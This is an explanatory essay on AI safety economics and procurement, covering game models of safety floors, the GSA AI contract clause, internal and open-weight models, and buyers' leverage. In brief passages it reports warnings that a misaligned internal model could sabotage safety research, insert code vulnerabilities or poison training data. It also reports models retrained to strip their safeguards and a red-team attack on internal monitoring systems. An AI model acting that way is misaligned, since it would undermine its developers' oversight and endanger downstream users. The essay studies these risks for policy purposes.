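Now suppose the regulator requires customers to reach at least 0.9. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9, because the developer knows that the customer will bring the product up to 0.9 even if the model arrives with no safety at all. The developer therefore supplies 0, spends nothing on safety and earns 0.90. The customer does all the work at a cost of 0.81 and earns 0.09, which is still better than walking away.

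The regulator can fix this by adding a floor of 0.5 for the developer, which restores the original result. A floor of 0.4 would also be enough, because the developer would earn 0.74 by supplying 0.4 but 0.75 by supplying 0.5.

| Floors | Developer supplies | Final safety | Developer's profit | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Customer 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
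| Customer 0.9, developer 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Customer 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Customer 1.2, developer 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, a customer floor backfires only if it lies between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. Above 1.0, the floor makes the product safer, but at the customer's expense. With a floor of 1.2, the developer supplies just enough safety to keep the customer from walking away, and the customer earns nothing.

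Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor on the customer will backfire under any revenue split that gives each company a share. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer's share is larger. They also found backfiring in simulations of 49,686 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. In an illustration with three customers in different fields, a floor on customers alone made two of the three products less safe.

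Their other, more encouraging main result is that a pair of floors slightly above what the companies would choose for themselves can leave both companies richer and the product safer, as the last row of the table shows. Without a rule, the companies could not keep to that deal. Once the developer had supplied 0.6, the customer would earn 0.85 by stopping at 1.1, but only 0.84 by continuing to the promised 1.2. That would leave the developer with 0.74, less than it earns with no deal, so it would not supply 0.6 in the first place. Regulation makes the promise binding, which Laufer and colleagues suggest might help explain why some AI companies openly ask to be regulated.

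In the game, the regulator is assumed to measure safety and punish every violation, and a customer is assumed to be able to make up for whatever the developer leaves out. The second assumption is often doubtful. A tool maker could check dictated drug names against a list, but it could do little about a hidden backdoor in the voice model.

### How fees carry the demand for safety upstream

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring. In Tsoy's game, one provider (the developer) sells access to its model to several competing customers. The provider first invests in safety. Each customer then negotiates its access fee and decides how much safety work to do itself. Finally, the customers compete for sales.

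In the basic version, only the customers pay for accidents. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot wrongly advises people about cancelling a booking. The cost of serving each unit of demand is:

*a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β*

Here *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and *b* measures how costly the avoidable accidents are. The provider collects *n* examples for safety training, and the customer collects *k*. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because general training data helps less than the customer's own data. A larger *β* means accidents fall faster as training increases.

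The provider invests even though it pays for none of the accidents, because a safer model is worth more to its customers. With a subscription, the negotiated fee covers the provider's running costs plus a fraction *φ* of the customer's gain from using the model, where *φ* is the provider's bargaining power. Suppose that ten travel agencies would each save $1 million if the chatbot's model were safer, and *φ* is one half. The provider can raise its fees by $500,000 per agency, or $5 million in all, so it will make the improvement if doing so costs $4 million.

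If the improvement costs $7 million, the provider won't make it, even though the agencies would save $10 million between them. This is why Tsoy expects the provider to underinvest in many cases. The agencies would gain by paying the extra $2 million together, but each negotiates separately, and only after the provider has spent the money and can no longer threaten to withhold the improvement. Tsoy suggests that subsidizing the provider, partly through a tax on the industry, could help.

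Customers, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a company with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals. But competition also reduces profits, which leaves less to spend, so adding competitors can lower safety in some conditions.

Tsoy attributes the absence of backfiring to differences in how the two papers treat costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the price seems especially important. In Laufer's game, the companies fix their shares before anyone invests, so the customer bears the cost when a developer cuts safety. In Tsoy's, customers have more work to do when a provider cuts safety, so the model is worth less to them and they will pay a lower fee.

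Suppose the companies in the worked game instead negotiate a fixed fee after the developer has invested, and the fee is half of the customer's gain. Without a rule, the developer again supplies 0.5 and earns 0.75, and the product reaches 1.5. If a regulator sets a customer floor of 1.4, a developer that supplies nothing earns only 0.42, so it has no reason to cut back.

In Tsoy's game, a safety floor on customers changes nothing if they already meet it, and a higher one never reduces the provider's investment. A floor on the provider never makes the final product less safe. But very strict floors could lead customers to give up on AI or the provider to leave the market.

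Tsoy also considers what happens if a court or legislature moves some existing liability from customers to the provider. The provider raises its fees to match, and safety and profits stay the same, so on this account it doesn't matter who bears the duty. But the result depends on every customer being able to negotiate and every company being able to pay. It may not hold for a small customer that buys on standard terms with a cap on what it can recover.

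Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. Tsoy's formula assumes that accidents become steadily rarer with more training and that their number is proportional to use. These assumptions may hold for harms such as bad travel advice, but they fit poorly when a model helps someone make a biological weapon, because a single failure could cause a catastrophe and most of the victims would have no connection to the customer.

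### When a buyer's condition reaches the developer

A hospital that sets a safety condition for the X-ray tool imposes something like a customer floor on the tool maker. If a flow-down clause passes the condition on to the voice model's developer, it also works like a developer floor, which in Laufer's game prevents the developer from leaving all the work to the tool maker. An enforceable contract could also let both companies commit to a level of safety that neither would reach alone, as regulation does in the game.

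That requires someone to measure the developer's part separately. If the hospital tests only the finished tool, it cannot tell from a score of 0.9 whether the developer supplied half of the safety or none of it. The developer must also agree to the clause. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act provides for voluntary model terms for contracts between developers and product builders, but that the AI Office has not yet published them.

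Developers' standard terms tend to shift responsibility to their customers. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a review of the terms for AI coding tools, quotes OpenAI's requirement that users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". A product builder that accepts such terms while promising its own buyers a safe product takes on a duty that the developer does not share.

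When nobody passes the condition on, its effect depends on whether the developer earns less when its model becomes less safe. A large customer that renegotiates every year, or can easily switch to a competitor, is closer to the case Tsoy describes. A small customer locked into a fixed price is closer to Laufer's, especially if the developer can replace the model during the contract.

In Laufer's setting, the damage can spread to other customers. Suppose the developer in the worked game has two identical customers and pays only once for the model's safety. With no conditions, it supplies a safety level of 1.0 and both products reach 1.5. If buyers of one product demand 1.4, the developer profits by cutting the model's safety to 0.5. That product falls to 1.4 and the other to 1.0, even though the other product's terms did not change. This effect is smaller for smaller customers. If only one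 of ten identical customers faced such a condition, the developer would cut the model's safety by at most a tenth.

### Harm to people outside the contract

In both games, companies invest in safety because it earns or saves them money. They have no such reason to prevent harm to someone who isn't a buyer and can't make them pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about contracts, which divide losses between the provider and deployer of a system but allocate nothing to the person it harms.

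In the worked game, even companies that cooperated perfectly would stop at a safety level of 2.0, where their joint profit is greatest. If each unit of safety also saved outsiders 1 in harm, the best level for the companies and outsiders combined would be 3.0. Counting harm to outsiders usually raises the ideal level, but Tsoy finds an exception. If most accidents are unavoidable, making a product slightly safer could increase its sales so much that total harm grows.

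Customers sometimes want things that harm others. In late December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an image-altering feature to its chatbot Grok. People used it to undress women and girls in photographs, and it produced millions of sexualised images without the subjects' consent, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. In one lawsuit, teenagers in Tennessee say that abusers made such images from school yearbook and homecoming photos. The teenagers had not bought anything or agreed to any terms.

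The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reported that they accuse the companies of avoiding safeguards when designing and launching Grok. According to Harrison Dupré, Virginia alleges that the business saw allowing sexualised images as a chance to make more profit, and both states claim that weak safeguards were meant to attract users. These claims are unproven, and the company responded with a long statement about protecting children. If the states are right, though, revenue rose as safety fell, which is the opposite of the assumption in both economic models.

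xAI has tried to place responsibility on users instead. It sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Pursuing abusers may deter some of them, but only the developer could have changed what Grok would produce for all the others.

A business customer might still care about outsiders because of its reputation or values. But it has less reason to pay for protecting them than for protecting its patients or clients, and even less if its competitors don't pay to protect outsiders.

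### Models used only inside the developer

AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). During that time, the models have no customers who could set conditions. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more power. Companies may use versions that comply with any request, and let them edit code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. An outside customer would rarely get such access.

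User complaints, independent research, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny can reveal problems with a released model. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. An internal model can also change continuously because no customers need a stable version, so a test report could be out of date within days.

Customers have an indirect interest in how developers use models internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or compromised internal model could manipulate safety research, insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the training data of later models. Anthropic has disclosed that staff widely used its Mythos model in the later stages of the model's own development. A hospital that buys a later model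 could inherit a flaw introduced by an internal one, and testing the finished product might never reveal it.

California's SB 53 covers internal use, but Kwon and Casper find that it leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined and gives the state summaries rather than the underlying test data. They also think it lacks an independent way to verify those summaries. But by their reading, a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, could penalise a company only for systems released to outsiders.

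### Freely downloadable models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run a copy. A buyer can refuse to use such a model, or require the company hosting it to accept safety conditions. But the developer may never sign a contract with anyone, and the people most likely to misuse the model will not impose conditions on themselves.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b has more than three million downloads a month from a single website, and that people have retrained thousands of downloadable text models to disable their safeguards. A developer that runs its own model can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this for copies on other people's computers.

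These limits apply to regulators too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that a developer cannot retract a model once people have downloaded it. Digital fingerprints may help trace modified versions, but they are harder to preserve when users can alter the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers cannot make users install a fix, although websites can remove a dangerous model so that it is harder to find. The report also estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones. A duty to test before release is therefore far more useful than one that begins afterwards.

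In Tsoy's game, the mere availability of a free model lowers the provider's fees, because customers have an alternative, but it does not change how much anyone invests in safety. If customers switch to the free model, safety generally falls, because they lose the benefit of the provider's extra investment and have only their own.

### Consumer products

When a developer sells its own chatbot to the public, there is no business customer between them that has lawyers, a testing budget or a large contract to withdraw. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms that EU consumers had to accept in November 2025 for six services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Le Chat and DeepSeek. Two people coded each service's terms using a list of 59 questions, and an adjudicator helped them settle disagreements.

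The terms of all six services disclaimed any assurance of quality, even for paying consumers, and let the provider change the service without notice. If the provider changed the terms, consumers had 30 days to accept or leave. The terms made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the provider's rules, even though users had no control over how the model worked. Pandit and colleagues excluded business accounts, so their findings don't show that large customers face the same terms.

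Consumers have some power even without negotiating, because a chatbot developer sells under its own name and a scandal can drive users away. But consumers can respond only to dangers they can see. Few people can test how a chatbot behaves after weeks of conversation with a lonely teenager, and a parent may learn about a problem too late.

### Conditions on the whole company

A large enough buyer can set conditions that go beyond the product it is buying. It could refuse to deal with any developer that lacks adequate controls on internal models, or that releases downloadable weights without testing them first. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends audits this broad, covering a company's internal use of AI, information security and safety decisions as well as its products. It also recommends that governments require such audits when they buy AI, with especially strong requirements for health and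 defence.

Conditions on a developer's general practices are a good answer to the complaint that buyers can influence only what they buy. A hospital's contract might cover one voice model, but such a condition would also protect people who have never used that model. Some evidence suggests that outsiders can find problems inside a developer if they get enough access. Charnock and colleagues report that a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

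Few buyers have much reason to ask a developer for safer internal research. A hospital that insisted on it would face a difficult negotiation, while most of the benefit would go to others. A government has more reason to ask, because it is supposed to protect the public as well as its own departments, but it would still struggle to verify that the developer had kept its promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that the two highest of its four grades of assurance are not yet feasible. A developer that gives its model away may also have no sale to lose by refusing.

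## What do governments demand when they buy AI?

A government that buys an AI system can set requirements its legislature has never enacted. So far, the US government has mostly used this power to protect its own data, keep out models under foreign control and discourage suppliers from building political views into their products. Few of its terms would make a model safer for the public. The main example of these terms is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can order from. GSA spent seven months revising the clause and made it mandatory for new AI purchases on 19 October 2026.

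### How a policy becomes a duty

A purchasing policy binds officials. A company owes nothing under it until the company signs a contract that contains the policy's terms.

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants an AI assistant that drafts letters to claimants. A contracting officer, who has authority to sign and change contracts, issues a solicitation (an invitation to bid) that includes the GSA clause. A software company that bids accepts the clause as part of its offer. Before the award, the officer decides whether the company is "responsible", meaning fit to do the work. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a memo to GSA's buying staff, requires the officer to give a rejected company written reasons so that it can fix the problem before the next competition.

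After the award, the agency can enforce the clause. The company has to report certain changes to the assistant, and the agency can test the assistant. If the tests go badly, the agency can stop using it and tell the company what to fix. If the company does not fix the problems, the officer can terminate the contract for cause, and the company may have to pay for removing the system. The company can challenge the termination before an appeals board or in court.

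The heaviest sanction is debarment, a ban on new federal contracts. Under the procedures Koses sets out, failures that persist or affect more than one contract may justify it. The company has 30 days to respond to a proposed ban and can ask for a hearing if it disputes the facts. For a company with large federal sales, debarment could cost far more than the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation of the state laws. But only the government can use these remedies. A claimant who receives a wrong letter cannot enforce the clause because they are not a party to the contract.

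GSA put the clause into force through a class deviation, which is agency policy that departs from the published regulations for a whole class of contracts. In late September, GSA added the AI clause to Koses's January 2026 memo, RGO-2026-01. Officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it in solicitations issued from 19 October. They may also add it to an existing contract if the supplier gets something of value in return. The clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. A class deviation is quick to adopt, but a later administration could also drop it without going to Congress.

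### Three versions in seven months

GSA told suppliers in January that it planned to add AI terms to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. The first full draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), followed on 6 March. It covered all AI systems, including those that a contractor only used while performing the contract, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* pointed out. It banned foreign AI, even as a component. The government would own a system's inputs and outputs, and could use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". Suppliers had no say over such uses, and the system was not allowed to refuse a request because of its maker's policies.

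GSA (2026) accepted comments on this draft until 3 April but said it would not formally respond to them. It then rewrote much of the clause and published a second draft on 17 June, this time in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) was open for comment until 3 August, and GSA held a public listening session in July.

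The June draft covered only large language models. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) compared the two drafts term by term in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. GSA had replaced the ban on foreign AI with criteria about who controls a model and whether a foreign government could compel disclosure of data. It had also limited the government's licence to the work in the contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also highlighted new protections for contractors, including a cap on some costs and a chance to correct a breach before termination.

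However, GSA had made the supply chain rules more complicated. Separate flow-down clauses covered developers, system operators, integrators and service providers, and a company with several of these roles had to accept several clauses. *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reports that by mid-July, contractors thought the draft was better but wanted more changes.

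GSA received more than 75 comments on its proposed AI clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes two opposing complaints. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it does not control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected to placing duties on the publisher of a downloadable model, which may never see any government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or stop a commercial provider's staff from reading content. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models and asked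 for a phased start.

All of these commenters would save money under a weaker clause, but together they identified a real problem. The platform company that signs the contract can't change the model, and the developer that can may not have signed anything.

### What the final clause requires

GSA settled the dispute mainly by following the data. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describe the result.

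| Subject | Final term | Earlier drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data | March: all AI systems, including contractors' own tools. June: language models only |
| Safety | Notice within seven days of a change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or reduces performance | Much the same |
| Safety, bias and ideology | Government may run its own automated tests | Much the same |
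| Any concern | Government may suspend use at any time | Suspension only until the supplier fixed performance problems |
| Data | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data | June: duties depended on a company's role |
| Ideology | "Reasonable efforts" to answer factual questions accurately and objectively | "Unbiased AI principles" and a ban on embedding partisan judgements |
| Foreign control | Contractors need not pass these requirements down for fully open models or open-source components | March: total ban. June: criteria |
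| Cost of removal | Contractor pays at most 25% of the affected order's value | March: no cap. June: a cap with the percentage left blank |

Under the final clause, a contractor can now use AI in its own offices without triggering the requirements, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. But the clause also expressly includes document and productivity tools with AI features, whereas the June draft exempted a model inside a common product such as a word processor. This widens the scope in an important way, because much of the AI that officials use will probably arrive inside software they already have.

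Most of the clause concerns data, and these terms protect the government from its suppliers but do little for anyone else. The June draft barred suppliers from using government data to train models or plan their marketing, and required technical controls to stop their staff from reading it. The final version also protects "government usage context", which means records of model use that could reveal what the government is working on. For example, the number of queries an agency makes about one country might reveal an investigation even if nobody saw the queries.

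### How far the safety terms go

The seven-day notice is the term most directly about safety. Suppose an update to the benefits assistant makes it more likely to help a user write malicious software. The supplier has to tell the government, and the agency can then decide whether to keep using the assistant. No state frontier law requires companies to give customers this information. Letson and colleagues think suppliers will need new monitoring to comply, because model updates often change behaviour in subtle ways.

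In the March draft, however, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, so a contractor that tested rarely would have had less to report. The notice could also come after the change had happened. The June draft separately required 30 days' warning before a planned material change, such as replacing the model, but the government still had no veto over what the developer did for its other customers.

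The right to test could make up for poor reporting. Under the March draft, contractors had to provide tools that let the government run automated tests on the system as government staff used it. This matters because a model can behave differently once a company has added instructions, documents and filters. The government could keep its questions and methods secret, which makes it harder for a supplier to tune a model to the test but also harder for an honest supplier to know what to improve.

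The clause gives the government a right to test but does not require any agency to use it. Automated tests are also much less thorough than the examinations that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. An agency could run thousands of questions overnight and still miss a weakness that a skilled attacker would find in a week.

Suspension is a stronger power because the government can stop using a model at any time, without waiting for a regulator or proving that anyone broke the law. But an agency that has rebuilt its work around an assistant may hesitate to turn it off, and the developer will keep selling the same model elsewhere.

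The 25% cap limits only what a supplier pays toward removal costs. If the benefits agency's order is worth $4 million and removing the assistant after a termination for cause costs $1.5 million, the supplier pays at most $1 million and the agency pays the rest. Losing the rest of the contract, or future contracts, could easily cost the supplier more.

### When the duty reaches the developer

Tying flow-down to data makes sense for a clause about protecting data. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, argued for this in a comment that Will quotes: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." For safety, though, the company that developed the model is often the one that matters most.

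Whether the clause applies to a developer now depends on how the contractor gets its model. If the benefits assistant sends each request to the developer's own servers, the developer handles government data and has to accept the duties. If a cloud company runs a licensed copy and the developer never sees the data, the duties seem to apply to the cloud company but not the developer. They also don't apply to a developer whose free model the contractor has downloaded. In Laufer's game, placing a safety duty on the customer alone can lead the developer to do less about safety.

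The main contractor remains responsible for following the clause whatever its suppliers do. It must use its best efforts to vet them and must report any material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours. It can show compliance through flow-down clauses, documented checks and signed statements from subcontractors. A signed statement is cheaper than an audit, but the contractor may have no way to verify it.

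The treatment of open models depends on how much their developers publish. A fully open model's code, weights and training data are all available for inspection. An open-weight model comes with its weights but without the training code and data. Contractors don't have to pass requirements about foreign ownership or control down the supply chain for fully open models, but they do for open-weight models. The distinction makes some sense because outsiders can look for tampering more easily when they can see everything. But the exception doesn't depend on whether a model is safe to use, so a fully open model from a careless developer would still qualify.

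### Ideology and refusals

The political terms came from a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order also requires contracts to make suppliers pay for removing a model if they break the contract and do not fix the problem. The March draft of the GSA clause named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. By September, GSA had removed most of this language.

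Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quotes Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcoming the changes. She thought they showed that the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. But contractors still have to supply documents about the principles on request, and the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, worried that nobody knows what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the new wording to put pressure on a supplier, though with less room than before.

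This vagueness is more serious because the government can suspend a model at any time. A supplier that loses business after a secret test may not know whether its model was dangerous or merely expressed an unwelcome view. It would then have a reason to please the current administration as well as to make the model safer.

The ban on refusals could weaken safety directly. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the March draft would affect filters and other guardrails that operate while a model is running and are stricter than the law requires. The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer could therefore keep the caution it had trained into the model, but might have to remove a separate filter that blocked, for example, the profiling of individuals from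 commercially available location data. Such profiling may be lawful, but a developer may have publicly promised not to support it.

Letson and colleagues found the ban largely unchanged in the June draft, even though GSA had narrowed the licence around it. Will's account of the final clause does not mention the ban. The same conflict arose over the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of the models it buys. In both cases the buyer used its purchasing power to reduce a developer's control over dangerous or objectionable uses, so public purchasing can remove safeguards as well as add them. There are respectable reasons to reduce that control, since a democratic government may not want a private company to decide which lawful tasks its officials can perform.

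### The White House memos

The GSA clause implements instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which oversees how agencies buy and use technology. In April 2025, OMB issued memos on how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22). A third memo, M-26-04, followed in December 2025 and explains how to apply the unbiased AI principles.

M-25-21 contains more about safety than the GSA clause. It applies special rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and give those affected a way to appeal. If the system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it. However, the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement,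 and the agency judges its own compliance.

These duties fall on the agency as deployer and affect the developer only when the agency needs something from it, such as test results or a description of the model's limits. M-25-22 therefore tells agencies to negotiate terms that let them monitor a system after buying it. It also tells them to avoid dependence on one supplier, prefer American AI and forbid suppliers from training public models on the government's non-public data without consent. The March GSA draft shows how the memos work together, since it required contractors to provide any information an agency needed for the impact assessment under M-25-21.

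This division of work makes sense if the agency knows what to ask for. The benefits agency understands its claimants better than the model's developer does, and can check whether a letter explains the right of appeal. But it is much less able to find out that the developer trained the model on corrupted data.

### California's order

In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on AI companies that want state contracts. It gave the state's purchasing and technology departments 120 days to recommend new certifications. Companies would have to explain and attest to their safeguards against illegal content, such as sexual images of children, and against harmful bias and violations of civil rights.

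The order addresses harm to the public more directly than the GSA clause does. The teenagers in the Grok lawsuits were not customers of xAI, but a company with weak safeguards against such images would have to explain those safeguards to California before selling to the state. Explaining them is easier than proving that they work, so the order's effect, like that of SB 53's frameworks, depends largely on whether officials can reject a vague answer. The order is an instruction to officials, and suppliers have no obligations under it until the certification appears in a solicitation or contract.

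California and the federal government now disagree about which safeguards a public buyer should want. A developer selling to both might have to convince California that it restricts harmful uses and assure a federal agency that those restrictions will not interfere with the agency's use of the product. The developer could offer two versions, at some cost, or sell to only one of the two governments.

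### Europe's model clauses

European public buyers can use model contract clauses for AI that a network of procurement specialists drafted with support from the European Commission. The network's updated version, published in March 2025, has a full set of clauses for high-risk systems and a lighter set for the rest. These clauses are separate from the model terms for developers and product builders, which the AI Office has yet to publish.

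The full set of clauses turns the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into promises to the buyer. The supplier must operate a risk management system, control the quality of its data, keep technical documents and logs, and design the product so that people can oversee it. It must also fix a system that does not meet these requirements and help the buyer explain how the system reached a decision. The buyer can audit the supplier. The clauses leave out ordinary commercial matters such as payment and liability, so buyers attach them to a longer contract.

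Europe's delay of the high-risk rules has made the clauses more useful. A city that buys a system for screening benefit claims in early 2027 could require risk management from the first day of the contract, although the law will not require it until December of that year. But the clauses are voluntary, so each buyer has to choose them, and a supplier with other customers may refuse. GSA needs much less coordination because it can insert its clause into a catalogue that many agencies use.

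The European clauses also cover in more detail how a supplier builds and maintains its product. GSA's clause gives the buyer more freedom to test and suspend the product, but requires less evidence that the supplier has managed risk well. Ideally, a buyer would have both that freedom and that evidence.

### The objection to regulation by contract

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, argues that governments should not rely on purchasing to control public-sector AI. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sanchez-Graells calls such reliance a "regulatory hallucination". The article focuses on the United Kingdom, where no general AI statute sets requirements, so public buyers have to set them in contracts.

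The argument begins with the technical knowledge that public bodies often lack and struggle to hire. A buyer needs it to turn a broad aim, such as fairness, into something measurable, compare suppliers' promises, and check the product for years afterwards. A buyer without it depends on the supplier to explain what is possible and whether the system works. The contract terms are therefore undermined by the same gap in knowledge between buyer and supplier that justified them.

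A buyer also has a conflict of interest. It usually wants the system, perhaps because it needs to cut costs or ministers have promised modern services. Strict checks would delay the project, and reporting a failure would expose the buyer's mistake. An independent regulator has no project to protect. The conflict is worst when the system harms people whom the buyer has little reason to please, such as people it suspects of benefit fraud.

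Finally, a buyer that can't write its own requirements will borrow them, probably from technical standards that industry experts helped write or from the supplier's own policies. Industry then decides what counts as acceptable, even though the contract may look like public control of a private company. Sanchez-Graells proposes instead that an independent authority set binding requirements for the public sector's use of AI and approve systems before public bodies adopt them.

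GSA's recent conduct supports parts of this argument. In the memo, Koses advises buying staff to take questions about the new rules to GSAi, the agency's chatbot, before emailing a colleague. The advice is about reading regulations rather than testing models, but it suggests that specialists may be hard to reach. On 27 October, eight days after the clause took effect, Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported that GSA had negotiated a 40% discount on agencies' use of Claude models, with no minimum purchase. Getting good prices is GSA's job, but the agency is also encouraging other agencies to buy from the AI suppliers it writes conditions for.

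There is also some evidence of borrowed standards. The March draft let contractors use existing commercial documents to show compliance, such as system cards, in which developers describe their own tests. The drafting history is less one-sided. Suppliers won the cap, the narrower flow-down and softer duties to check subcontractors, while civil liberties groups won cuts to the ideological terms. GSA also widened its power to suspend a model, which suppliers probably did not want.

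### What purchasing can add

The best reply to Sanchez-Graells is that purchasing gives a government powers it would otherwise lack. No independent authority approves AI for US agencies. GSA went from a full draft to a mandatory clause in 227 days without a new statute. The clause gives agencies the right to test the product they use and the right to stop using it the same day. SB 53 provides neither. An independent authority created later could use the same contract rights to get information.

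A central team could also solve the skills problem by testing a model once and sharing the result with every agency, so the benefits agency would not need its own laboratory. Suppliers could not easily object, because each new GSA contract contains the same right to test. The central team would also have less stake in any one agency's project, which would reduce the conflict of interest.

The False Claims Act, a federal fraud law, offers another check. A company that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the federal government can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Employees can bring the case and keep part of the money, so enforcement does not depend on officials, who may prefer to avoid trouble. However, the statement has to be specific enough to be false, and a promise of "reasonable efforts" is harder to test in court than a promise to notify within seven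 days.

A public buyer also has its own reasons to care about some harms. If the assistant gives claimants wrong deadlines, the benefits agency will face complaints and appeals. It will bear much less of the harm if criminals use the same model to attack a hospital. Sanchez-Graells's objection is therefore strongest where the victims are outsiders, and purchasing is more promising as a way to make the agency's own services reliable and secure.

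### Do agencies check?

Contract rights achieve little if agencies don't use them, and the available evidence on federal oversight is discouraging. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the lists of AI uses that federal agencies must keep. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five gave complete information about each of their uses. The review predates the current memos and did not examine suppliers' compliance, but an agency that does not know what AI it has can hardly check whether its suppliers are meeting their contract terms.

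Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed a small sample of 19 employees from seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). They found that cities often acquire AI outside the conventional purchasing process, so the staff who would review it may never see it. A department can, for example, start using an AI feature in software it already owns without inviting bids.

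The GSA clause has been mandatory for less than seven weeks, too short to judge its enforcement. How well it is enforced will depend largely on whether agencies run the tests it allows. If they don't, they will rely on contractors to report most breaches, and contractors may not look for them.

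## How much power does a large buyer have over an AI developer?

A developer will generally accept a buyer's condition if refusing would cost it more than complying. Refusing can cost it the buyer's own business, and also its business with anyone who has to follow the buyer, such as the buyer's contractors. The condition bites when

*p · (B + F) > C*

Here *B* is the developer's profit from the buyer, *F* is its profit from those who must follow the buyer, and *C* is the cost of complying. The buyer may be bluffing, so *p* is the chance that it will leave and take the others with it.

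Suppose a hospital group brings a developer $1 million a year in profit and asks for a safety test that costs $5 million a year. The developer will refuse, even if it is certain to lose the group. But if other hospitals that bring in $9 million a year in profit buy only what the group approves, the developer has $10 million a year at stake. It will then pay for the test if it thinks the hospitals would probably leave otherwise.

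The cost of complying can include much more than engineering. A developer might lose other customers who dislike the change, or employees who joined because of the policy it is giving up. This makes *C* hard to measure from outside, and observers can explain almost any refusal afterwards by supposing that *C* was high. The test is more useful for comparing buyers than for predicting exactly what a developer will do.

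### What weakens a buyer

If only two or three developers make a good enough model, a buyer's threat to leave is less believable. The buyer may also have fewer real alternatives than there are AI companies. Anthropic, for example, went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects, and a competitor without clearance could not have replaced it immediately.

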